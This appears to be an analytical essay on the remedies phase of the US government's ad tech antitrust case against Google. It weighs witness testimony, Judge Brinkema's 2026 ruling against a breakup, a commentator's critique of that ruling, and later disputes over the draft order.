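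Montoya overstated the agreement when she wrote that technical experts, publishers and ad tech companies had "unanimously" supported structural remedies. In *Court testimony highlights the risk and disruption*, Mulholland (2025), Google's head of regulatory affairs, quoted several witnesses who disagreed. Jason Nieh, a professor testifying for Google, said a breakup would be a very complicated software project that might fail. Google's engineering director for the product said that someone could build the separated system, "but it won't work". The chief executive of wikiHow, a publisher that depends on advertising, said the prospect of change scared her.

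Witnesses on both sides had a stake in the case. One was Google's own engineering director, Bjedov worked for Facebook, and another of Montoya's witnesses, the head of the ad tech company PubMatic, was suing Google for damages. Montoya disclosed these affiliations in her article. The most useful testimony for Google may therefore be that of the government's own economist, Robin Lee. According to Mulholland, he conceded that a breakup would be unnecessary if behavioral remedies were well designed and enforced. That does not settle Layser's question of whether anyone could enforce them.

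### Judge Brinkema's ruling and Montoya's response

Montoya thought the hearings pointed to a harsher outcome than in the search case. On September 2, 2026, a year to the day after Mehta's decision, Brinkema rejected all of the government's structural proposals. Her opinion stayed sealed for another two weeks.

Brinkema concluded that a breakup was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya (2026) explained the judge's reasons in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*. Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex, and that making Google share data and work with competing products would serve the same purpose. She agreed with Google that courts do not use divestiture for illegal tying. She also held that a structural remedy is not meant to guarantee that a monopolist will have no reason to break the law again. The government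 also had not found a committed buyer for AdX.

Brinkema did accept an important part of the government's case, rejecting Google's argument that ending a monopoly is not a proper aim of a remedy, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Google must connect both AdX and DFP to Prebid, open-source software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. AdX must also send real-time bids to competing ad servers, so that a publisher can leave DFP without losing those bids. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance. The department said its pursuit of a breakup had also produced concessions, because Google's executives kept offering new promises while testifying.

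Montoya called these remedies "a good first step". She thought it was an important change that AdWords will no longer be able to send bids to Google's own products unless this serves the advertiser's goals. But she noted that most of the remedies were uncontroversial and that some had come from Google. She was disappointed that Judge Brinkema had rejected nearly all the protections against retaliation and had exempted DV360, the tool that large advertisers use. The order will last six years instead of the 15 that the government wanted. Brinkema expects Google to need up to 15 months to make the changes, so Montoya was right that they will have only about five years to end the monopoly.

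Her best criticism concerns the lack of a committed buyer for AdX. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit to buying it before examining it, which is normal in any acquisition. If judges require a firm buyer before ordering a sale, governments will rarely be able to ask for a sale. She also objected that Brinkema had given too little weight to evidence that Google replaced one unfair practice with another and had violated remedies in other countries. That evidence matters more than the lack of a buyer when choosing between breaking up Google and imposing rules on its conduct.

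Montoya thought that commentators had paid too little attention to AI's part in the decision. Brinkema acknowledged that AI had changed ad tech less than search, but feared that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could arrive before a long breakup was finished. Montoya compared this with Mehta's reasoning and said that events since his ruling had shown the opposite of what he expected. She cited an article about Google expanding its AI search "as AI rivals encroach", which is weak evidence that those rivals pose no threat. The commentary on Mehta's data remedies supports her better. In 2025, Google handled around 15 billion searches a day, while one estimate put ChatGPT's search-like requests at 38 million.

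Other observers found Brinkema's decision easier to defend. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* noted that federal enforcers had now failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, and that the ruling showed how legally and practically difficult such cases were.

The two sides were still disputing the details of the order in October. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reported that they had submitted a 41-page draft judgment with their competing versions in brackets. The government wanted Google to open AdX within six months, while Google wanted twelve, with up to 24 for publishers outside the United States. They also disagreed about the monitor's powers and access to data, on which enforcement will depend. Brinkema had not yet signed the draft.

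The Justice Department had left open the possibility of appealing the refusal to order a breakup. Later that month, the newspaper company Gannett, the *Daily Mail* and other publishers opposed Google's attempt to pause their own ad tech lawsuit in New York. They argued that Google's appeal in the government's case was no reason to delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.
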